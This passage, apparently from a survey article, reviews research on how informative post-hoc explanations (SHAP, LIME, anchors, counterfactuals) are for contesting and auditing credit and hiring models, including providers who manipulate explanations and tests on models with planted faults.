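Their definition starts from F, the set of models that the reader considers possible. Learning the applicant's score narrows F to the models that give that score. Learning the explanation narrows it further, to the models that would also produce that explanation. Now draw a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, the models that remain can produce fewer combinations of predictions on the sample than the score alone allowed. (An earlier version of the paper compared how well the two sets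 of models could fit random labels. An explanation that fails the current definition also fails the older one, so the new negative results are stronger.)

The loan model passes easily. Suppose the reader knows only that it gives each of the four kinds of applicant a score between 0 and 1, and that the reference data contain all four equally. Once they know that this applicant scored 0.5, the other three scores could still be anything. SHAP's two numbers tie them together. If an applicant with neither income nor savings scores t, then

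- an applicant with both scores t + 0.7
- an applicant with only high savings scores 0.7 − 2t

and t must lie between 0 and 0.3. Every remaining model gives an applicant with both at least 0.7, so the reader can deduce that higher savings would have reversed the refusal. But they can't deduce whether a saver with low income would get a loan, because that score could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

The deduction fails when features take continuous values and the model may be a decision tree of any depth. With the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from all the reference data, the numbers depend only on the overall average and on the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A random sample almost never contains such a case. A deep enough tree can therefore match any list of predictions on the sample and produce the required SHAP numbers in regions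 too small for the sample to hit. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other methods:

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors | Trees of unlimited depth, if precision is below 100% | Trees of limited depth; any tree if precision is exactly 100% |
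| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth and continuous functions, if a closer one might exist | Trees of limited depth; the other classes too if it is certainly the closest |

The last two rows have practical consequences. In a sufficiently complex model, the exceptions to an anchor with 95% precision could include any particular person a reader asks about, even though the anchor seems to describe a whole region. If a counterfactual is known to be the closest, every case nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Most software searches by trial and error and cannot guarantee that it has found the closest counterfactual, so its results show the decision at only one other point.

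The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as any anchors among them do not overlap. This includes the thousands of SHAP values that developers often average to understand a whole model. However, the definition counts only models that the reader can exclude with certainty. A reader who is content to call some models unlikely might learn a good deal, but Günther and colleagues leave that question open. Every tree in use also has a definite depth, so the negative results matter most to a reader who does not know how complex the model is, such as an applicant who receives only an explanation.

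### Explaining the score or the decision

There is another problem with attribution that doesn't depend on complexity. SHAP usually explains the score, while the applicant cares about the decision. In the original loan calculation, income has the larger number, but lowering the applicant's income would still lead to a refusal. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a sharper example with three yes-or-no features. The system approves a case that scores at least 1, where

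score = A + B + 10·A·C + 10·B·C

A case with all three features scores 22. Relative to a case with none of them, SHAP attributes 6 points each to A and B and 10 to C, even though C never affects the decision. Without C the case scores 2 and still passes, and with only C it scores 0 and fails.

Applying SHAP to the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, fixes this example by giving A and B 0.5 each and C nothing. But a system that requires both A and B produces the same values, even though losing either feature changes its decision, whereas the decision in this example changes only if both are lost. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a rule in which a feature gets a weight of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel, although removing it reverses the decision.

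They propose a counterfactual explanation that avoids these problems. It is a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are replaced with chosen reference values, but not when only some are. They tried it on 71,938 Lending Club loans, using a logistic regression and a simulated lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the same features as most important for two of the refused applicants. But one refusal had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large.

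Fernández-Loría and colleagues then considered only income and loan size for the applicant with 15 explanations. Changing either was enough for approval. When they lowered the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but SHAP gave each feature 0.5 before and after the threshold change. Counterfactuals describe the decision better here, at least if the applicant sees the whole list. An applicant who receives only one of the 15 explanations also has an incomplete account.

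Counterfactuals of this kind also depend on reference values. One of the refused applicants asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower and earned $9,065 less. Compared with what the lender would expect of similar approved applicants, the loan was only $123 too large, but the income was $32,568 too low. Loan size alone explained the refusal when the averages were the reference values, but switching to the expected values left income as the only explanation.

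A single decision has many counterfactuals when a model has many features, because different combinations of changes can reverse the decision. Which one is closest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning £3,000 more or by borrowing £4,000 less. Measured in pounds, earning more is closer. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by the feature's typical variation. If that is £10,000 for income and £20,000 for loan size, the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so borrowing less is closer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user set a cost for changing each feature. For example, an infinite cost for changing sex prevents the explanation of a man's heart attack warning from suggesting that he change sex. These choices of distance and cost can make an explanation more useful, but the model doesn't determine them.

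### Showing that a decision was wrong

Changing a decision and showing that it was wrong require different evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines recourse and contestability as counterparts. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that they would probably not have repaid, and wants to change both their likelihood of repaying and the decision. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid.

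Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own aims. The lender wants to approve people who will repay. Since it can't observe this in advance, it approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying exceeds a threshold. A refusal can then be open to challenge at four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence they assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Overruling facts |
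| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features justify approval | Wrong feature values; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some similar case | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | LIME |

They argue that common explanation methods reach only the two lowest levels, even when the applicant combines them with a correct intuition about lending. In one of their examples, a deep decision tree trained on German credit data refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether the error is the refusal or the hypothetical approval.

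LIME shows even less, because its explanation can conflict with a sound intuition even when the decision is right. Suppose an applicant's true probability of repaying equals x, a single feature between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for x up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x for higher x. For an applicant with x = 0.6, LIME correctly reports that the estimate falls as x rises, which conflicts with the sound intuition that it should rise. The estimate is wrong, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but both numbers exceed 0.5, so the approval is right. The same is true of every approval for x between 0.5 and 0.7.

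The argument about Anchors is less convincing. The intuition here is a rule that certain facts are enough for approval. If that rule is correct and the applicant meets it, the refusal is wrong, and the applicant doesn't need an anchor to prove it. The paper's numerical counterexample avoids this problem only because the rule covers values below 0.5 and the person in the example is at 0.55. In practice such rules have exceptions, so the anchor is still weak evidence. It can show the applicant which rule the model used instead.

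Freiesleben and colleagues consider three other kinds of evidence stronger. The first comes from *predictive multiplicity*. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, so the same data and procedure can yield many models that are about equally accurate but give different decisions for the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve. Whatever the right decision is, at least 30 models are wrong. In general, if the lender has recorded a person's features correctly, the probability that a model from this process decides wrongly about that person is at least the share of models that refuse or the share that approve, whichever is smaller.

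But this bound applies to a model drawn at random, not to a refusal already made. If refusal is the right decision, all the errors come from the 30 models that approve. A 70–30 split therefore shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a review, but it doesn't prove the applicant should have got the loan.

Applicants have a more direct argument when a feature value is wrong. If the lender recorded low savings for someone with high savings, correcting the record raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and a lender that trusts its model has to approve the application. Applicants can make this argument only if they can see their data and test corrected values on the model.

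Overruling evidence is a fact that the model never considered, such as saved drafts from a student accused of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues support its use with a theorem that ideal decisions based on more information contain no more errors on average than those based on less. This is true when the decision threshold is 50%, but not in general. Suppose every applicant has a 91% chance of repaying and the lender requires 90%. The lender approves everyone, and 9% of its decisions are wrong. A new fact then shows that half the applicants have a 100% chance of repaying and the other half have an 82% chance. The lender now refuses the second half, although 82% of them would have repaid, so 41% of all its decisions are wrong. The lender may still prefer this result because it avoids every default. The example doesn't refute the general principle of using all the evidence, but the theorem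 doesn't show that a particular fact should overturn a refusal.

### How much proof a challenge needs

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, judge some counterfactuals more favourably, partly because they define contestability as having enough evidence to trigger a review, a lower standard than having enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, an odd counterfactual such as the one from the German credit data might be useful. But as Freiesleben and colleagues note, most models make errors somewhere, so a lender that reviewed every such case might have to review nearly every decision.

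The two papers differ more clearly over discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think that is sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, whether or not this is the closest counterfactual or the model's prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside, so their theorems don't rule out such a demand. Their conclusion that explanations are too weak to overturn a decision is best read as a claim about mistaken predictions.

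Even here, the applicant needs the right counterfactual. A model might still reject someone if only their race or only their sex were changed, but accept them if both were changed. With five legally protected yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. A relevant counterfactual is also not always sufficient. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could show that his test result caused the rejection, but not that his illness caused the result or that the illness was irrelevant to the work.

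Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In one of their examples, a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because her file contains the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, whereas showing her the file would reveal it directly.

Another of their examples combines a counterfactual with overruling evidence. A model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But the man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which medical fact to bring up, although it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

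Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They limit the number because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to test other inputs. Neither group tested its proposal with real applicants, so the number of queries people would need is unknown.

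### What simpler models and narrower questions can rescue

Some of the negative results disappear when the model is simple and the reader knows that it is. In a linear model, SHAP's number for a feature is the feature's slope multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. A reader who knows that difference can divide by it to get the slope, which is exactly how the score responds to the feature. This fails only when the applicant's value equals the average, because the attribution is then 0 whatever the slope. For trees, Günther and colleagues' results suggest giving the depth limit along with the explanation. That makes the explanation informative in their sense, though it may still contain too little information to be useful.

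Even a simple model can be hard to explain. The Lending Club model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, but its SHAP values didn't show what would change a refusal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of features is correlated, attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions, although attributions to whole groups can succeed. A lender might therefore do better to report one combined number for correlated features such as income and savings than a separate number for each.

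Attribution is more reliable when it answers a narrower question. When the refused applicant is compared with the approved applicant who has high income and high savings, the −0.4 for savings is the entire difference between their scores, and the refused applicant would gain 0.4 from having high savings. That fully answers "Why did I score lower than this person?" An auditor can rely on the answer if the lender fixed the question and the reference applicant before calculating the numbers. Otherwise, the lender could choose a reference applicant with low income and low savings and truthfully report that savings contributed nothing.

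## What can be proved about auditing a model through its explanations

An auditor usually has to judge a whole model, for example by finding out whether a lender's model ever uses an applicant's age. The lender may keep the model secret but let the auditor submit made-up applications and receive a decision and an explanation for each. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out in *XAudit* how many such queries an auditor needs and whether explanations reduce that number.

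### The auditor's problem

Call two applicants a pair if they differ only in age. Let s be the share of all possible pairs in which the model approves one applicant and refuses the other. If s is 0, no decision depends on age. The auditor chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate δ, and has to meet two conditions:

- If s = 0, the auditor always reports that the model ignores age.
- If s > ε, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the auditor reports that the model uses age.

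The definition promises nothing for values of s between 0 and ε, because finding a very rare effect could take any number of queries.

The simplest method needs no explanations and works for any kind of model. The auditor tests random pairs until one gets two different decisions. If s is above ε, the probability that n pairs all miss the effect is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 299 pairs (598 queries) are enough.

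### One honest counterfactual

Explanations can cut this number if the auditor also knows what type of model the lender uses. They help most with a linear model, which adds up weighted features and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose the total is

score = 6·income + 3·savings − 2·age

with each feature measured in standard deviations, and an applicant falls 4.9 points short. The auditor asks for the closest approved applicant, measured by straight-line distance. A step of a given length raises the score most if it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The shortest way to approval is therefore to raise income by 0.6 and savings by 0.3 and to lower age by 0.2. This adds 3.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 4.9 points over a distance of 0.7.

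The closest approved applicant has a different age, so a single query proves that the model uses age. If age had a weight of zero, changing it would add distance without adding points, and the closest approved applicant would be the same age. Learning all the weights from decisions alone takes more queries as the number of features grows.

The result depends on how the lender measures distance. Under Wachter and colleagues' measure, which adds up the scaled changes in all features, the closest approved applicant has 0.82 more income and the same savings and age, if the three features vary equally. This explanation is honest, but an auditor who applied the one-query rule to it would wrongly clear the model.

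The test also covers only the feature the auditor names. Yadav and colleagues mention home zip codes, which can act as a proxy for race in lending. An auditor would have to suspect the zip code and test it separately.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor gives the auditor a region in which the model makes the same decision, and some regions are more helpful than others. Suppose a model approves anyone whose savings exceed a secret threshold, and the auditor asks about an applicant with savings of 80. The anchor "savings of 80 or more are approved" adds nothing, because the auditor could already infer it from the approval. The anchor "savings of 55 or more are approved" shows that the threshold is no higher than 55. In the worst case every anchor is unhelpful, and for linear models Yadav and colleagues can then guarantee no better result than an auditor could achieve with decisions alone.

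More typical anchors did better in the experiments on three datasets. The auditor treated up to 30 points from each anchor as extra cases with known decisions. On census data about incomes, the auditor estimated the model's weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries. The test was easier than a real audit because every point from an anchor came with the right decision, whereas real anchors usually allow some exceptions.

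For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision, such as "income below 30,000, then savings below 5,000". An auditor who is looking for sex as a feature first checks whether it occurs in the path. If it doesn't, the auditor alters one of the values in the path so that the next query takes a different branch. In the worst case this continues through the entire tree. The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower, as the results for trees with a maximum depth of 15 show:

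| Dataset | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

These averages come only from trees that used the feature. To clear a tree that never uses it, the auditor has to continue until no unexplored branch could contain it, which is close to the worst case. Paths are therefore better for showing that a model uses a feature than for showing that it doesn't. Even a path that includes sex shows only that the tree tests it, since both branches may end in the same decision.

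### Checking the explanations themselves

All these savings assume that the lender answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues point out that the auditor cannot detect a lender that answers every query from a model other than the one being audited. They also consider a lender that falsifies only its explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of its true decisions.

In the linear example, such a lender could return an applicant with 0.82 more income and the same age, and claim that no approved applicant is closer by straight-line distance. The auditor can confirm with one query that the model approves this applicant. To disprove the false claim, the auditor has to find a closer approved applicant, and Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling at random within the claimed distance. With three features, about 1.5% of that region consists of approved applicants. If the model had 17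 more features that it ignored, the share would be about one in 11 million.

Detecting false anchors also takes many queries. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, estimating an anchor's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries. Testing random pairs for a 1% effect took only 598. They conclude that an auditor who expects lies is better off ignoring the anchors.

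Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors in a weaker position, such as job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations a company gave them. These auditors cannot test the company's system on invented applicants. They only want to know whether the explanations match the company's decisions.

In this setting, an explanation consists of a region around a case and a simple rule for that region. Anchors have this form, and LIME roughly does. The results don't cover SHAP, because it specifies neither a region nor a rule. An explanation fails if its rule gives the wrong decision for more than a chosen share of the people in its region, and the auditor has to estimate how many explanations fail.

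To do this, the auditor needs other people who fall into the same regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditor with far fewer cases, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. If the smallest region covers one person in 1,000, the auditor needs about 10,000 applicants to get ten people in it, or about ten million if it covers one in a million.

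Regions this small are easy to produce. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Around any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. Real data are less difficult than nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features, because the anchors method looks for large regions.

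An auditor who can choose the queries avoids this problem, because an anchor takes 18,400 queries however small its region is. But the auditor must then know which people are likely to occur in the region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections of regions, no fixed number of samples is enough to learn the average decision in each region, even for someone who knows the model completely. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with low savings except those with a guarantor. The anchor "low savings: refuse" has a precision of 99% if one low saver in 100 has a guarantor and 80% if one in five does, and the auditor can't learn that share from the model.

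### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that auditors should expect problems because those who provide explanations don't always benefit from making them informative. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has to justify a refusal benefits from one that the applicant can't use to contest it.

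The bank can influence the explanation without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient with the same prediction from both. A provider who dislikes one model's explanations can switch to another model that is about as accurate.

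A provider can also manipulate explanations. Many explanation methods test the model on unrealistic altered inputs, and a provider can change the model's outputs for those inputs without changing any real decision, making a biased model appear to rely on acceptable features. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys this problem and concludes that explanations of a finished model cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. Certifying this would require knowing how the explanation would change if the same person belonged to another group, which data about existing people can't show without causal assumptions.

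Bordt and colleagues therefore advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. For the linear model, about two dozen queries can replace the single counterfactual, and the auditor has to trust only the lender's decisions. The auditor starts with one refused and one approved applicant, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. After 20 halvings, the two remaining applicants are almost identical but lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The auditor then makes a large change to age alone, in each direction, which will reverse a decision unless the weight on age is negligible.

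### Comparing groups directly

Another direct test compares how often the model approves people from different groups. For any model, about 770 people from each of two groups are enough to estimate the difference in approval rates to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving that margin of error requires four times as many people.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to reduce this number while revealing less of the model. Each query contains one person from every group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. If a hiring tool rejects the woman in a query and selects the man, the answer is −1. If it selects both or rejects both, the answer is 0, and the auditor doesn't learn which happened. For a tool that selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the answers average −0.2, however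 the auditor pairs the women with the men.

In this active method, the auditor chooses queries based on earlier answers and asks only about inputs for which the remaining candidate models would give different answers. In tests on three datasets, its estimates after 1,000 queries were generally much more accurate than those from direct sampling or from reconstructing the model. Reconstruction sometimes had almost no error, but it gives the auditor a copy of a model that the owner may want to protect.

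An auditor who uses this method must know which group each person belongs to, and auditors of hiring tools often don't. The auditor also needs a pool of realistic people and a suitable set of candidate models. Like the impact ratio, the method can't show which group the model makes more mistakes about.

It also cannot show what causes a difference, only where the difference is large. For example, in the COMPAS reoffending data, the gap between racial groups varied with the number of earlier arrests. But Ajarra and Basu warn against reading such patterns as causal effects of a feature on the model. A gap can arise because the model uses race, because it uses a proxy for race, or because the groups differ in ways that matter for the task. A model can also use sex without producing a gap, if doing so helps as many women as it harms. Comparing the model's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ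 only in sex would reveal this, so an auditor may need both tests.

Ajarra and Basu also allow for an owner who falsifies some answers. The auditor then asks about many similar combinations of people and takes the most common answer. In five runs on a linear model of the COMPAS data, with a 40% chance of an attack on each answer, the average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But for an audit of 1,000 queries with a 5% error rate, the formal guarantee requires about 530 repeats of each query at that level of attack. It also assumes that each answer is more likely to be true than false, so it does not cover an owner who answers the whole audit from a cleaned-up model.

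### What prior knowledge and access restore

An auditor with independent knowledge of the task has some defence against a cleaned-up model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has correct answers for a set of cases and becomes suspicious if the provider's answers contain too many errors. It proves that this check fails if the provider knows what the auditor expects, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor therefore has to keep the labelled cases private and can't rely on a public dataset.

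Private data help the auditor more when the prediction task is easy. Suppose an auditor tests a lender's model on 500 men and 500 women, and the model approves 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The lender can remove the gap by approving another 100 women during the audit, which changes 10% of the answers. Assume each change adds an error. If the task is so hard that the auditor must tolerate errors in 20% of cases, a lender whose real model errs in 8% can make all 100 changes undetected. If the auditor tolerates errors in only 2% of cases and the real model errs in 1%, the lender can change only about ten answers undetected, which reduces the 20-point gap by two points.

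Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with audits of up to 5,000 cases. The gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero when the task was to recognise whether a celebrity in a photo was smiling. When the task was to predict employment from census data, a provider could still hide some of the gap in the largest audits.

Cryptography can prevent a provider, such as a lender, from switching models between answers. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights. Each LIME explanation then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient confirm, without seeing the weights, that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof doesn't protect against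 a committed model designed to look harmless on the altered inputs that LIME uses.

Auditors can check the most when they have access to the model itself. With the file of a decision tree, an auditor can list every node that tests age without querying the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that when explanations cover very small regions, the only option is a third party with more access of this kind. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who also has the source code and training data can rule out manipulated explanations and retrain the model with other settings, but still can't determine which of several valid explanations is the right one. The auditor would also need proof that the lender uses the model in the file, and a sample of real applicants to run through it.

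## Tests on models with planted faults

Proofs show what an explanation can reveal in principle, but developers also want to know how often a method finds actual defects. This is hard to measure on ordinary models because nobody has a complete list of their faults. Researchers therefore plant a known defect in a model, confirm that it changes the model's behaviour, run the explanation method, and check whether the defect appears in the result.

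A fair test also needs clean models for comparison, since a method that flagged every model would find every planted fault. And it matters whether the people reading the explanations know what to look for, because a developer who already suspects a particular defect can often test for it directly.

### Attribution and spurious signals in images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on image classifiers in which they had planted four kinds of fault. These methods give each pixel a number, and software displays the numbers as a heat map.

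To plant a spurious correlation, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network chose the animal paired with the background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps also highlighted the backgrounds. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, they scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map. This reference made high scores easier to reach, because the researchers had weighted it by an attribution for the background alone. Against a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

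Attribution did worse on the other faults:

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Backgrounds that predict the class | Most heat maps highlight the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | The map for a mislabelled image looks much as it does when the label is right (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Reset weights, starting from the network's top layer | Maps from Guided Backprop and several related methods barely change |
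| Images of a kind the network never saw in training | Some maps look like those from a suitable network, though the pixel rankings mostly disagree |

The result for reset weights is the most damaging for the methods concerned, because a heat map that stays the same after the weights in part of the network are reset can't show what that part does.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A normal model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but the testers mostly based these ratings on the wrong predictions, which they could have seen without any explanation. The model with the spurious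 background got 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its heat maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended it. People may depend more on heat maps in tasks less familiar than dog breeds, where they cannot recognise a wrong prediction.

In those tests, the researchers knew that the background was the problem. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They took X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that marked one class. A model counted as spurious only if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. It counted as normal if each signal moved fewer than 10%.

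When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heat maps resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps for normal models also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though those models ignored it. A developer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

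The map cannot highlight the tag if the developer examines only images without it. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps from spurious and normal models differed on such images, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. This difference is little help in practice, because a developer has one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

The user study gives more direct evidence. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

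| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw explanations without a warning became less keen on the spurious model, but the median participant was undecided. Seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of the normal model just as much, so it seems to have made them more doubtful in general. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so the user has to think of the tag first.

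These results are consistent with LIME's early success on newsgroup posts. Attribution works best when, as in those posts, the signal behind the fault is visible in the case being explained and the reader recognises it as irrelevant.

### Turning attributions into verdicts

Even an accurate attribution can mislead when someone uses it to judge a decision. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) trained a simple scoring model on US census data, using high income as a stand-in for passing a job screening. The model learned a bias from the data, so Barach did not plant one. To find the decisions it affected, Barach set each person's sex, race and age group to the values of the advantaged groups and recalculated the score. This changed 8.0% of the decisions, including 0.9% that went from rejection to a pass.

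An auditor who looked for the changed decisions using only the protected features' share of total attribution size would have done worse than guessing. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged decision, the changed one had the higher share only 26.5% of the time. Barach had used this measure in an earlier version of the work.

The share fails because it does not account for how close the candidate is to the threshold. Suppose everyone starts with 16 points and needs 50 to pass. One candidate gains 2 points for qualifications and loses 8 through protected features, so protected features make up 80% of the total absolute attribution. She scores 10, and without the loss she would still fail with 18. Another candidate gains 36 points and loses 4, so the protected share is only 10%. She scores 48, and without the loss she would pass with 52.

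The change in score identified the changed decisions far better, ranking them correctly 96.3% of the time. That figure is partly circular, because the same recalculation defines which decisions count as changed. Closeness to the threshold, which contains no information about bias, reached 88.3%. The change in score still helped decide which cases people should review. The 5% of decisions with the largest changes included 55% of the rejections that the recalculation reversed, but finding 80% of them required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

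For a linear model, the change in score is the sum of the protected features' attributions when the advantaged group is the reference. The attributions therefore contained the information the auditor needed. The problem arose in going from a score to a decision, as it did in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples.

A language model can introduce new errors when it puts attributions into words. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-risk model from 32,581 loan applications, averaged its SHAP and LIME scores, and gave the main factors to a small language model to describe in two or three sentences. They checked one case, an applicant who wanted to borrow $92,000, equal to a year's income. The credit model estimated a 94% probability of default.

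The text listed the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture as raising the risk, but the attributions scored all three as lowering it. It omitted the loan size, whose attribution of +0.33 was about three times the next largest. Pratama and Tseng suggest checking each text automatically before anyone reads it, which would have blocked this one. The check would confirm that the text names only factors from the supplied list, gives their directions correctly and includes the one with the largest attribution.

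One case can't show how often such errors occur, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so a current one might do much better. But even a better language model would receive the same flawed input, an average of the LIME and SHAP results. It is unclear what that average means, because the two methods measure different things and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A narrative could report the average accurately and still describe the credit model badly.

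### Searching for groups with high error rates

Subgroup failure analysis starts from the model's errors, so its users don't need to spot a suspicious feature in a heat map. They have to choose which groups to examine, either by hand or with software that searches for them.

If the data are in a table, software can enumerate combinations of features. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 40 groups defined by the presence or absence of one property, 760 defined by two, and 9,120 defined by three. The software calculates the size and error rate of each group and reports the worst. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes two well-known programs of this type. Slice Finder, from 2019, tests groups during the search and limits false findings with a method called alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery adds to it.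 SliceLine, from 2021, counts with matrix arithmetic, so a computer can handle many groups at once.

Images don't come with a table of properties, so Domino (2022) uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as points in the same space. Domino clusters images that lie close together and have similar errors, then looks for phrases near each cluster. It might describe a cluster of misclassified images as "a bird on water".

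In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on four datasets with known error groups, such as land birds photographed on water, men with blond hair and cats outdoors. They planted the faults themselves in the fourth dataset, MNIST-Sum, where the task was to add two handwritten digits. They coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, so that a model would tend to fail on the other 10%.

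For each known error group, the recovery score is the fraction of the ten most typical images in the best-matching discovered cluster that belong to that group. A score of 0.7 means that seven of the ten images belong to the group on average.

| Method | How it forms groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Similar images with similar errors | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
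| GEORGE | Clusters within each class | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of generated attributes | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
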